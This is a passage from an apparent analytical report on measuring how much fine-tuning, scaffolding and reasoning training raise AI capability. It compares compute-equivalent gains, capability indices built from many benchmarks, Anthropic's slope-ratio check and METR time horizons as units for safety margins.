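| Process-based feedback, compared with an ordinary verifier | about 8 | 0.001% | 1 |
| AlphaCode's methods for choosing among programs | about 6 | 0.45% | under 2 |

The main limit of the conversion is that a CEG depends on the test as well as the enhancement. Toolformer's gain is equivalent to more than 20 times the training compute on some tests, but it has no gain on another. CEG expresses gains on different tests in the same unit, but someone still has to decide how to combine them.

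### When extra compute buys little

A CEG compares the gain from an enhancement with the gain from more pre-training, so it can be large because the gain from pre-training is small. If multiplying training compute by F adds g points, an enhancement that adds d points has a CEG of F^(d/g). The table below returns to the process-based feedback example, with the same 8-point gain in every row. The gains from extra compute are invented, except for the 20, which is real.

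| Points bought by 200 times the compute | CEG of the same 8-point gain |
|---|---|
| 40 | 3 |
| 20 | 8 |
| 10 | 69 |
| 5 | 4,800 |
| 2 | 1.6 billion |

The last row is 200^(8/2), or 200^4. In each case a user of the model would notice the same improvement. The CEG becomes so large only because pre-training has almost stopped helping. If pre-training had stopped helping altogether, the CEG would be undefined.

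The survey contains a similar case. On a question-answering test, moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which used an estimated ten times the compute, raised the score by 15 points, while replacing a simpler agent with LATS raised it by 39. The same formula gives 10^(39/15), or about 400 times the training compute. Davidson and colleagues call that figure very uncertain because they had only two data points for the line. For one model fine-tuned on scientific papers, they got a result above a million and concluded that a straight line was the wrong shape.

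The estimated gain from chain-of-thought prompting depends heavily on which models are compared. The first estimate, about 9, came from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had too little training for its size. It would have scored higher with better training, so the comparison understated the value of compute and overstated the value of the prompt. Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with data from Lanham and colleagues, whose models were probably better trained, and got between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. Some of the drop may have occurred because these tests involved less mathematics.

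The prompt helped most on the eighth test, yet the formula gave 0.05, as if the prompt had cut the model's training compute by 95%. Without the prompt, the larger model had scored lower than the smaller one, so the fitted line sloped downwards. Davidson and colleagues rightly call the estimate meaningless, but an automatic calculation across hundreds of tests could include such a number without anyone noticing.

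For many agent tasks, C′ does not exist, because a bare language model can't browse the web or run code, however much compute went into training it. Davidson and colleagues gave no CEG for most of the scaffolds they reviewed, including one that let GPT-4 plan and carry out chemical syntheses with laboratory equipment. They suggest comparing one agent design with another instead, which would measure progress in scaffolds but could not give a CEG for the first working scaffold. This is a serious gap for a safety policy, because multi-step cyber attacks and automated research are tasks of this kind.

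Davidson and colleagues concede most of this but reply that the estimates are still informative in aggregate. Experiments can identify the cases where more compute doesn't help, and analysts can then correct or drop them. They argue that the remaining cases show that cheap enhancements can improve a model as much as a 10- to 100-fold increase in pre-training compute would.

This reply is only partly convincing. Averaging cancels errors that point in different directions, but several of these errors inflate the gain. Inventors of a technique tend to publish the tests on which it does well, and both undertrained large models and the rule of keeping the highest ratio make the gain look larger still. However, many of the entries are lower bounds, so they may understate the gain. The survey is good evidence that a technique that uses little compute can replace a great deal of pre-training on some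 tasks, but it can't establish whether a typical gain is 3-fold or 30-fold, which one would need to know to set a safety margin.

### A gain that changes with scale

An enhancement also often helps small and large models unequally, so a single CEG for it may not hold across model sizes. Solved examples in the prompt did little for the smaller GPT-3 models, and small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools.

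Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plain model trained with compute C scores 20 + 10 log₁₀ C and an enhanced one scores 20 + 15 log₁₀ C. At C = 100, the scores are 40 and 50. The plain model would need C = 1,000 to reach 50, so the CEG is 10. Davidson and colleagues point out that it is just as valid to define the gain as the factor by which the enhancement reduces the compute needed for the same performance. The enhanced model reaches 40 at a C of about 21.5, so by this definition the gain is about 4.6. The two definitions agree only when the gain is the same at every scale.

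Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, avoid the conflict by treating the CEG as a function of compute, f(C). The new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. In the invented example, f(1,000) is 10 and f(100) is 4.6, so both answers are correct, but for different values of C.

Gundlach and colleagues' experiments on pre-training methods show how large the effect can be. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target for text-prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Their models had at most 29 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, so their figures for larger budgets are extrapolations. They estimate a factor of about 77 at the compute budgets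 typical of 2017.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, found a similar pattern by training small models at two sizes. Some techniques helped at both sizes, with a combined CEG of up to 3.5. Others, which they expected to help mainly at large scale, did worse than the baseline in the smaller models but matched it as size increased. A developer who tested those techniques only on small models might abandon them.

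Neither team tested fine-tuning or scaffolds, though Gundlach and colleagues note that the effects of reinforcement learning and scaffolding may also depend on scale. If they do, a CEG measured on a small model could badly understate the same technique's effect on a company's best model. Direct evidence at larger scales is scarce. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which estimates algorithmic progress from benchmark scores, assumes in its main analysis that the gain is the same at every compute budget and leaves testing that assumption to future work.

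The measured gain also depends on the reference model. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large Transformers that all use the same improvement, a mixture of experts, in which only part of the network processes each token. The gain grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM but stays at a factor of 2 when measured against an ordinary Transformer. Checking Anthropic's informal estimate that post-training adds a factor of 3 a year would therefore require a fixed reference model.

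### Reasoning training

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first prominent reasoning model. Reasoning models are further trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates a CEG for this further training.

Epoch AI's method follows the four steps closely. It fitted an S-shaped curve that converts training compute into a score, using older GPT models with known scores and estimated compute. It then used the curve to find how much pre-training compute an ordinary model would have needed to match o1's score, and divided that by the compute used for GPT-4o, which was probably o1's starting point. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77% on the GPQA-Diamond science test, and 50% and 95% on a set of competition mathematics problems. The CEG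 was about 9 on the science test. Across the other tests and pairs of models, it ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

An S-shaped curve is more realistic than a straight line because no score can pass 100%. But the curve is nearly flat at the top, so the amount of compute equivalent to a score such as 95% is very uncertain. The equivalent training run may also be impossible, because too little text exists to pre-train a model with many times the compute of today's largest.

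Epoch AI made a second estimate with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assuming it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. This model can answer with or without extended thinking, so Epoch AI could separate the contribution of training from that of extra inference compute. The two contributions were roughly equal. Since compute-equivalent gains multiply, equal shares of a tenfold gain would be about 3.2-fold each. Extended thinking made the model's output 10 to 20 times longer.

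The assumption about Claude has since gained support. In December 2026, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Anthropic published the pre-training loss of its models, meaning their error in predicting text before any later training. The losses of three successive Sonnet models were nearly the same, while their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index rose from 130 to 133 and then to 140. Epoch AI compared the last two of these models. Such similar losses make it unlikely that better pre-training caused the improvement, though they don't prove that the models share one pre-training run.

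Epoch AI also had too few data points to fit a curve for Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok, and no compute estimates for Gemini. Better pre-training methods in newer GPT models make compute look more productive than it was, which tends to understate the CEG of reasoning training. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement, and guessing where a photograph was taken was among the tasks that gained little. Tenfold is a reasonable guess for early reasoning models on mathematics and science, but applying it to laboratory work or persuasion would require a separate test.

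### When the enhancement becomes most of the training

Davidson and colleagues could ignore the cost of fine-tuning because it was small. As late as 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models received about 100 times as much pre-training as post-training. Reasoning methods then made it worthwhile to spend far more on post-training. In Epoch AI's illustrative example, a developer who had been spending $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could get the same overall performance with $20 million and $2 million.

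Epoch AI thought that o1's reasoning training, done with reinforcement learning, used less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. OpenAI then increased the compute for reasoning training about tenfold between o1 and o3, which came out four months apart. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* predicted that at this pace, reasoning training would use as much compute as the largest training runs within about a year, and its growth would then have to slow.

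Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, a lecture on current training methods, judges that reinforcement learning now uses more compute than pre-training on balance. The company Reflection, for example, pre-trained its model Beam on 6,144 chips for just under four weeks, then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips for four weeks, which is at least 1.7 times as much chip time.

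Chip time is only a rough measure of compute, because during reinforcement learning the model spends much of its time writing out attempts at problems, which uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does. Epoch AI assumes in its cost estimates that chips reach 15 to 35% of their peak speed in pre-training and 5 to 20% in reinforcement learning. If the midpoints of those ranges applied to Beam, reinforcement learning would have used slightly fewer arithmetic operations than pre-training, despite taking more chip time.

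Published figures can differ by more than that. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early model made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, used one fifth as much compute as pre-training. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives 3.75%, apparently by comparing chip hours. Counting operations instead should lower that figure, so the difference in method doesn't explain the gap.

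A large enhancement cost changes what a CEG means. If the enhancement uses a fraction r of the original compute, the developer has spent C(1 + r) in total, and the fair comparison is

net gain = C′ / (C(1 + r)) = CEG / (1 + r).

For the verifier, r was 0.0005, too small to make a difference. If a reasoning method had a CEG of 10 and an r of 0.2, the net gain would be 8.3. With an r of 1.7, as in Beam's chip time, it would be 3.7. A safety team can still use the gross figure to see how much more capable the model became, but a developer needs the net figure to judge whether the money would have been better spent on pre-training. When enhancements had an r close to zero, the two figures were nearly the same, and an author could report one without saying which.

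Even r can leave out important amounts of compute. Developers often train a model on text that a stronger model has written, and few accounts include the compute used to train the stronger model. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning used less than 1% as much compute as pre-training for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, and less than 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. Both models did well after this training, but both had first learned from examples that other reasoning models had produced. The 2023 survey includes a similar case, Orca, a small model that learned from GPT-4's explanations and had a CEG of about 10. Davidson and colleagues noted that this method can't improve the largest models, because they have no stronger model to learn from.

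Unenhanced models are also disappearing. Developers now add worked examples of reasoning late in pre-training to prepare models for reinforcement learning, and Lambert doubts that a true base model with minimal reasoning ability still exists, even inside the companies. Without such models, nobody can draw the curve f(C) that step 3 requires. A tester can still measure the gain over the model the developer started from. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a coding model made by applying more reinforcement learning to Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that had already undergone a great deal of it. Scores rose by 5 to 6 points on many benchmarks, and from 44.2% to 50.0% on Cognition's own. Converting those points into a CEG would require larger and smaller versions of Kimi K3 with matching amounts of reinforcement learning.

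In 2023, then, an enhancement was something a developer added to a finished model with little extra compute. The 1% limit in Anthropic's first policy is consistent with this. The verifier falls well within that limit, but a second stage as large as Beam's would exceed it.

Compute was attractive as a unit because it tracked capability, but that link has weakened too. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that set new records, and *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that Anthropic's figure includes reinforcement learning. Radar Digital reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, now considers training compute an insufficient indicator of capability. A CEG can still work if it refers to one fixed family of models with one training recipe, but it can't serve as a general unit when companies get such different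 results from the same amount of compute.

### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning is now a main stage of training, it needs a curve of its own. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for one, mostly with a model of 8 billion parameters and mathematical problems whose answers a program can check. They found that the share of problems solved, R, follows an S-shaped curve in reinforcement learning compute C:

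R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R₀ is the score before this training, and A is the ceiling it approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a long run and used it to predict the rest. The run closely followed the prediction up to 100,000 GPU-hours.

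That is encouraging for forecasting gains, since the prediction came before the result. But it covers only a doubling of compute, with one fixed method and new problems of the same kind as the training problems.

The CEG is awkward to use when methods have different ceilings. Different training methods had different values of A, and changing the numerical precision of one part of the model raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. If a method has a ceiling of 0.52, and for simplicity R₀ is 0 and B is 1, it needs 3.3 times C_mid to score 0.40, 25 times to score 0.50, and 51 times to score 0.51. No amount of compute gets it to 0.55, which the better method can reach. The better method's CEG is therefore modest at low scores, enormous near 0.52, and undefined above it. Khatri and colleagues also found methods that were ahead at small compute budgets but behind at large ones, so their CEG would fall below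 1 as compute grew. Reporting A, B and C_mid separately avoids these problems, but gives three numbers instead of one.

Performance after reinforcement learning still depends on the pre-trained model. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that pre-training loss strongly predicts a model's performance after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and that the relationship becomes more regular as that amount increases. In mathematical reasoning, *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) finds that larger models learn more from each unit of reinforcement learning compute, although the advantage levels off. But at small compute budgets, a 32-billion-parameter model outperformed a 72-billion-parameter one because the same compute allowed it more training steps.

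With results like these, a developer could replace the single curve f(C) with a surface that gives performance for each combination of pre-training and reinforcement learning compute. Combinations that reach the same score would form a contour line on that surface, and the line's slope at any point would give the rate at which one kind of compute can replace the other there. This is probably the best way to keep the CEG usable for current models. It would be expensive, since each point on the surface requires a training run, and the rate would hold only for the tests and methods used.

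Inference compute would add a third dimension, and researchers already disagree about how much training compute it is equivalent to. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used OpenAI's published results to estimate that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees that inference is often the cheaper way to improve performance on tasks a model can already solve with enough effort, but cautions that the data are limited. It adds that reinforcement learning can make a model capable of tasks it could not have done with any amount of inference compute, and that reinforcement learning has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3, the models Ord's estimate is based on. If so, a developer who used his estimate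 today would undervalue further training.

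## Can a capability scale built from many benchmarks measure the gain?

A gain measured in percentage points depends on the test, and a gain measured in training compute depends on a curve that developers can no longer draw for their newest models. Another approach is to estimate the ability behind the scores on a single scale and measure the gain there. Epoch AI publishes such a scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* to give each model one number based on its results across many benchmarks.

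### How the index works

The statistics were first developed for testing people. Columbia Public Health's *Item Response Theory* describes a family of mathematical models that use people's answers to estimate a trait that can't be observed directly and place each person on a continuum. An examiner can compare two students who sat different exams if enough other students sat both.

The *Rosetta Stone* paper treats AI models as the students and whole benchmarks as the questions. It predicts the score of model m on benchmark b as

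score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

C_m is the model's ability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model should score 50%. The slope α_b sets how quickly the score rises as ability passes difficulty, and it is low for a benchmark whose questions range from easy to very hard. All three quantities are unknown, so a program searches for the values that best reproduce the recorded scores. The paper had 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

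Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the predictions, so the scale has no natural zero. The units are arbitrary too. Epoch AI sets both by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

In an example with invented numbers, Test A has a difficulty of 130, Test B has a difficulty of 150, and both have a slope of 0.2.

| Model's ability | Score on Test A | Score on Test B |
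|---|---|---|
| 130 | 50% | 2% |
| 140 | 88% | 12% |
| 150 | 98% | 50% |
| 160 | 99.8% | 88% |

A model that improves from 150 to 160 gains less than two points on Test A, which is saturated, but 38 on Test B. The models in between, which score neither 0% nor 100% on either test, show that B is 20 points harder than A. Once that distance is known, a single test is enough to place a new model. If s is its score, then

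C_m = D_b + (1/α_b) × ln(s/(1 − s)).

A model that scores 27% on Test B has an ability of 145, and one that scores 73% on Test A has an ability of 135. The two models are ten points apart, although they were given different tests. In practice, Epoch AI requires at least four benchmarks per model because one score is too noisy.

Epoch AI's data show the same pattern. GPT-5 mini on its medium reasoning setting had an index score of 142. It scored 78% on a mock school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath, and the fit treats both scores as measures of the same ability.

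The scale can therefore stay useful after any particular test stops being useful, as long as someone keeps adding harder tests and runs enough models on both the old and new ones. It is least reliable at the top. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so most of the data there lie on the flat part of the curve, and the *Rosetta Stone* paper says its difficulty estimates for those benchmarks are probably somewhat too high.

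### Scoring the same model twice

To measure elicitation with the index, a tester would enter one model as if it were two, once with the enhancement and once without it, and subtract:

gain = C(model with enhancement) − C(model without).

A capability scale deals with one problem with percentage points, which is that the same rise in ability can produce different gains on different tests. If a new scaffold raises a model's score from 88% to 95% on Test A and from 12% to 27% on Test B, the gains are 7 and 15 points, but both correspond to a rise in ability from 140 to 145 on the scale.

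Anthropic already has the data for this kind of comparison. In its own version of the index, described in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, it enters different configurations of a model, such as with and without chain-of-thought reasoning, as separate models. But the trend it publishes uses only each model's best configuration, so it doesn't show the differences between configurations.

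Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough measurement of the gain. The table pairs models that probably share their pre-training, using data from 1 September 2026, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Pair | Score without | Score with | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 133.1 (128.6–135.6) | 139.7 (137.3–140.8) | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B of July 2025, Instruct and Thinking | 139.0 (135.4–141.0) | 144.8 (142.7–147.6) | 5.7 |
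| Kimi K2 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 140.6 (137.4–142.4) | 146.1 (143.6–147.5) | 5.5 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro | 150.0 (fixed) | 150.3 (148.9–152.5) | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Pro | 153.3 (151.7–155.1) | 155.1 (153.0–157.2) | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro | 156.5 (154.6–158.4) | 158.6 (156.1–161.2) | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro | 158.7 (156.4–161.5) | 161.7 (159.0–164.9) | 3.0 |

DeepSeek made R1 from the base model behind V3. The names of the other pairs suggest a shared base but don't prove it. The gains in the top three rows combine the effects of reasoning training and the longer answers that come with it, and they are similar across the three companies. OpenAI's Pro versions probably differ from the standard ones mainly in using more inference compute. Their advantage seems to grow with each generation, which would fit AISI's finding that newer models make better use of large budgets,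 but each Pro gain is small compared with the intervals.

The intervals describe each model separately, so they are a poor guide to the error in the difference between two scores. If both versions took the same benchmarks, a mistake about how hard those benchmarks are shifts both scores together and largely cancels out when one is subtracted from the other, which doesn't happen if they took different benchmarks. Epoch AI refits the index 500 times on resampled data to get its intervals. A tester could calculate the difference in each refit and report how much it varies.

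DeepSeek's gain of 6.6 index points can be converted into training compute and compared with the earlier estimates. On the paper's original scale, 20 index points are 0.84 units. Among Meta's Llama models, ability rose by about 0.17 units each time training compute grew by a factor of e (about 2.7). At that rate, DeepSeek's gain is equivalent to about five times the training compute, or between four and ten times depending on which Llama family sets the rate. Given how rough both methods are, this agrees fairly well with Epoch AI's central estimate of ten times for reasoning training.

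### What the subtraction can miss

The index assumes that one number describes a model's ability, but many enhancements help with some tasks and not others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a scaffold raises a model's score on Test B from 12% to 50% but leaves its score on Test A at 88%. The estimated gain would be ten points using Test B alone and zero using Test A alone. If the two curves are held fixed, fitting both scores with the paper's least-squares method gives a gain of 9.9 points.

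Now suppose a different scaffold raises the score on Test A from 88% to 98% and leaves Test B at 12%. Test A alone would again indicate a gain of ten points, but the fit gives 1.7. A small change in ability barely moves a score near 100%, so the fit can match Test B closely while adding little error on Test A. This is sensible when one ability drives both scores. But when an enhancement helps unevenly, the reported gain depends on whether the improvement falls on tests in the sensitive range.

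A gain that every model shares can vanish altogether. If a better scaffold raises each model's effective ability on one benchmark by δ, then

σ(α_b × ((C_m + δ) − D_b)) = σ(α_b × (C_m − (D_b − δ))).

The fit can't distinguish more capable models from an easier benchmark, because both produce the same scores. If testers rerun every model with the new scaffold and replace the old scores, the fit will lower the benchmark's difficulty and leave the models' estimated abilities about the same. If they use the scaffold only for new models, the fit will overestimate those models' abilities by including the gain from the scaffold. The index draws on Epoch AI's own tests, which use consistent setups, and outside results, which generally don't use the same scaffold for every model. To keep the gain visible, a database would have to store old and new runs as separate entries, each labeled with its scaffold.

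With such labels, a statistician could try to split ability into parts:

C(m, s) = C_m + G_s + I(m, s).

G_s is what scaffold s adds for every model, and I(m, s) is the effect specific to pairing model m with scaffold s. If I(m, s) were small, a developer could look up G_s once and add it to any model's score. The corrected CORE-Bench results suggest it is large. Switching from CORE-Agent to OpenCode raised GPT-5.4's score by 34 percentage points and lowered Claude Opus 4.6's by 18. A tester therefore has to measure the pairings that matter, and most benchmarks have too few scaffolds to estimate the others.

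### Anthropic's slope ratio

Anthropic has instead used its version, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), to check whether its models were improving faster than before, because under its policy a sharp speed-up caused by AI counts as a danger sign. The version in the April 2026 system card covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own.

For each of its models, Anthropic takes the best score across reasoning settings and drops any model that did not set a company record. It plots the remaining scores against time and chooses a breakpoint. It then fits one straight line before that point and another after it, and divides the slopes:

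slope ratio = points per year after the breakpoint / points per year before it.

Anthropic did this with three breakpoints, one at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4.

The range is wide because the later line can cover very little time. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, only two months before the card. If the old trend is 15 points a year and a new model arrives two months after the last one with a score 8 points higher, the new rate is 48 points a year and the ratio is 3.2. If the same model had arrived after four months, the ratio would be 1.6. A 4-point error in its score would also change the ratio, to 1.6 or 4.8.

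Anthropic acknowledges that most of its benchmarks are too easy for Mythos Preview, which makes that model's score uncertain. Only a few tests and models connect its internal results with Epoch AI's, so it warns against comparing the two indices directly. It is most concerned about the choice of benchmarks, because another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. Anthropic removed groups of benchmarks and models to check that the ratio was fairly stable. It also refitted the index as it would have stood at each earlier release, to see whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears.

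That check matters because this kind of method produces false alarms. The *Rosetta Stone* paper tested a similar method on simulated data in which progress never sped up, and the method reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the record. On real data, the paper found a break in spring 2024 with a ratio of 1.95, just below its threshold of 2. A ratio of 1.86 from a handful of models is therefore weak evidence by itself.

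Later models make a lasting rise more plausible. In July 2026, Anthropic scored Claude Mythos 5 at 161.3 and Claude Opus 5 at 162.1, both above the old line. In September, it scored Claude Mythos 5.1 at 162.0, with a 95% interval of 158.2 to 169.0, and described that model as roughly on the trend since Mythos Preview.

Anthropic computes these intervals by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. The intervals show how much the score depends on the choice of benchmarks. They don't account for weak elicitation, because every refit uses the same test runs. If a poor scaffold had lowered all of a model's scores, the estimate would be too low, but the interval would be no wider.

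### From points to months

Dividing a gain by the trend turns it into time. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, also from April 2026, Anthropic put the trend before Mythos Preview at about 13.6 points a year and Mythos Preview 5.8 points above that line. Its lead was therefore

5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years, or about five months.

Anthropic called the error bars on Mythos Preview quite large. If they were about 4 points either way, as they later were for Mythos 5, the lead could be anywhere from under two months to almost nine. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* gives a similar figure for cybersecurity, putting the model around seven months ahead on a version of the index built from about fifteen benchmarks in that field.

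The public index had a comparable jump at the end of the year. Claude Fable 5.2 reached the record score of 174 in November 2026, according to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch AI's data. In September, Epoch AI had found that the record was rising by 14 points a year. Extending its trend line to November gives about 168, so Fable 5.2 was about 6 points, or five months, ahead of trend, at the very top of Epoch AI's predicted 90% range. This comparison is approximate because every refit of the index shifts old scores slightly.

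Elicitation gains can be converted into time in the same way. At 14 points a year, the 5.5 to 6.6 points from reasoning training in the table equal about five to six months of progress at the frontier. Anthropic's calendar rule needed a different conversion, because it counted months of fine-tuning and elicitation, whereas the index measures progress from all sources. To convert a gain into months of elicitation, a developer would have to divide it by the rate of progress from elicitation alone, which can't be derived from the index.

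### The trend measures total progress

The index can rise from one model to the next because of more pre-training, better data, fine-tuning, a new scaffold or a larger token budget, and it does not separate their effects. Two jumps at Anthropic illustrate the problem.

The Sonnet models with nearly equal pre-training losses gained ten points on Anthropic's index between June 2024 and February 2025, probably mostly because of what Anthropic did after pre-training. The gain is equivalent to 15 points a year, so over that period later training and longer reasoning may have produced progress as fast as that of the whole frontier.

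Mythos Preview's lead of 5.8 points seems to have had a different cause. Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* attributes it to the model's larger size, partly because Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, fell almost exactly on the old line. Anthropic has not published the reason. It wrote that the slope "does not, on its own, tell us why" progress sped up, and it interviewed the researchers involved, who attributed the advances to human research, without significant help from AI. If Mowshowitz is right, one jump came mostly from post-training and the other mostly from pre-training, but the index shows both only as higher scores.

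Comparing periods doesn't separate the causes either. Epoch AI finds that the record rose by 6 points a year among models without reasoning training and by 14 among those with it. Crediting the extra 8 points to reasoning methods would assume that pre-training contributed equally in both periods. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that heavier reinforcement learning, more inference compute and written-out reasoning all arrived within the same few months.

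One result in that report is weak evidence that the test setup matters. Progress sped up on the index, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics tests, but not on WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions, but adds that it has only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which makes a change hard to detect.

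The *Rosetta Stone* paper separates out one cause of rising ability, the amount of training compute. Using the rate from the Llama models, it estimates that with compute held fixed, ability would have risen by about 0.3 units a year instead of 0.55, or about 7 index points instead of 13. The estimate could be as low as 2 points or as high as 12. It also includes gains from better pre-training methods as well as from everything done afterwards, so it is closer to an upper limit on post-training's contribution than to a measurement of it.

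### Time horizon as the unit

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, could also serve as the unit. METR estimates it with the same kind of S-shaped curve as the index. If h is the model's horizon and t is how long a task takes a human expert, the chance of success is

P(t) = σ(β × (ln h − ln t)).

Here ln h replaces ability and ln t replaces difficulty. The index infers difficulty from AI models' scores, so the estimates shift as new results come in. METR determines difficulty by timing people or estimating how long they would take.

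A tester can state an elicitation gain in doublings, as log₂(h₂/h₁), where h₁ and h₂ are the time horizons before and after elicitation. In AISI's cyber tests, the higher token limit made the 80% time horizon about seven times as long, a gain of about 2.8 doublings. An official deciding on a safety margin would probably find "tasks seven times as long" easier to judge than a rise of several index points.

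The two scales agree fairly well. In the *Rosetta Stone* paper, a linear fit from the original ability scores to the logarithm of METR's time horizons explained 85% of the variation in the models held back for testing, compared with a median of 62% for fits from individual benchmarks. Epoch AI reports that when it launched the index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months.

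That exchange rate is risky to use far outside the range of scores where Epoch AI measured it. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 162 minutes, and models of that generation score about 150 on the index. Fable 5.2's score of 174 would imply a time horizon nearly five doublings longer, or about 75 hours, which is close to two working weeks. Checking that figure would require many tasks that take experts days or weeks, with reliable estimates of how long they take.

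Time horizons are also imprecise. METR's range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max spans more than two doublings, while Epoch AI's interval for the closely related GPT-5.1 covers 2.3 index points, or about half a doubling. The two groups calculate their intervals differently, but the difference in width is large enough to matter. If METR tested a model with and without a new scaffold separately, on different tasks, it could easily miss a doubling of the model's horizon. METR's trend over time has the same limit as the index, because each new model comes with new post-training and often a new scaffold.

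### Predicting a technique's effect from a model's ability

Observational scaling laws use a capability scale to isolate the effect of one technique. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto introduced them in 2024, using results from about 100 public models instead of training their own. They found that a few underlying abilities accounted for most of the differences in benchmark scores, and that model families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned training compute into those abilities. They used a model's position on scales of these abilities to predict how much it would gain from chain-of-thought prompting, and from sampling several answers and taking the most common one.

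Testers can fit two curves on the same task, one for models using the technique and one for models without it. The gap between the curves is the technique's effect at each level of ability. In this invented example, testers have measured models with ability scores of 130 and 140 and extend both curves to 150, assuming the log-odds of success rise linearly with ability.

| Ability | Without the technique | With it | Gain in points |
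|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 20% | 25% | 5 |
| 140 | 30% | 50% | 20 |
| 150 (predicted) | 42% | 75% | 33 |

The curves suggest that the technique becomes more valuable as models improve, so testing only the weakest models would have made it look nearly useless. They also give a figure for a model that nobody has yet tested with the technique. Of the approaches in this section, this one comes closest to what a safety policy needs, because it separates the effect of an enhancement from other progress and makes a prediction that a later test can prove wrong.

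The method requires results for many models both with and without the technique. These take little compute to collect for a change of prompt, but much more for an agent that runs for hours or for a round of reinforcement learning. The method also assumes that equally capable models benefit about equally, which may be reasonable for chain-of-thought prompting but is a poor assumption for scaffolds that companies tune to their own models. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are less than two points apart on Epoch AI's index, but CORE-Agent suited only one of them.

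## Can the gain be measured by how much training it takes to bring a capability out?

Fine-tuning can raise two models by the same ten index points but take five examples for one and fifty thousand for the other. A safety team should treat these models differently, because far more people can write five examples than can assemble fifty thousand. Researchers say that training elicits an ability if a few examples are enough to bring out something the model could already do, and that it teaches the ability if the model needs a large training run because pre-training did not supply it.

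The 1% cost limit in Anthropic's first policy was a rough version of this idea. It addressed how cheaply someone could bring out a dangerous ability in the model, but not how capable the model would then be.

A score alone can't distinguish a hidden ability from a missing one. gpt-oss-120b scored zero because it refused to answer, but a model that knew no biology could have scored zero too. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, observed something similar in small image generators. They trained a model on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked it for small blue circles, which it had never seen. For part of the training, it drew the wrong thing when asked but drew small blue circles when the researchers adjusted its internal values directly, so the ability existed well before ordinary prompts could bring it out.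 These were toy models, so the experiment doesn't show how common hidden abilities are in large ones.

### Counting the bits

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of how much a model had to learn. This measure, excess description length (EDL), estimates in bits how much usable information the model absorbed from its training examples.

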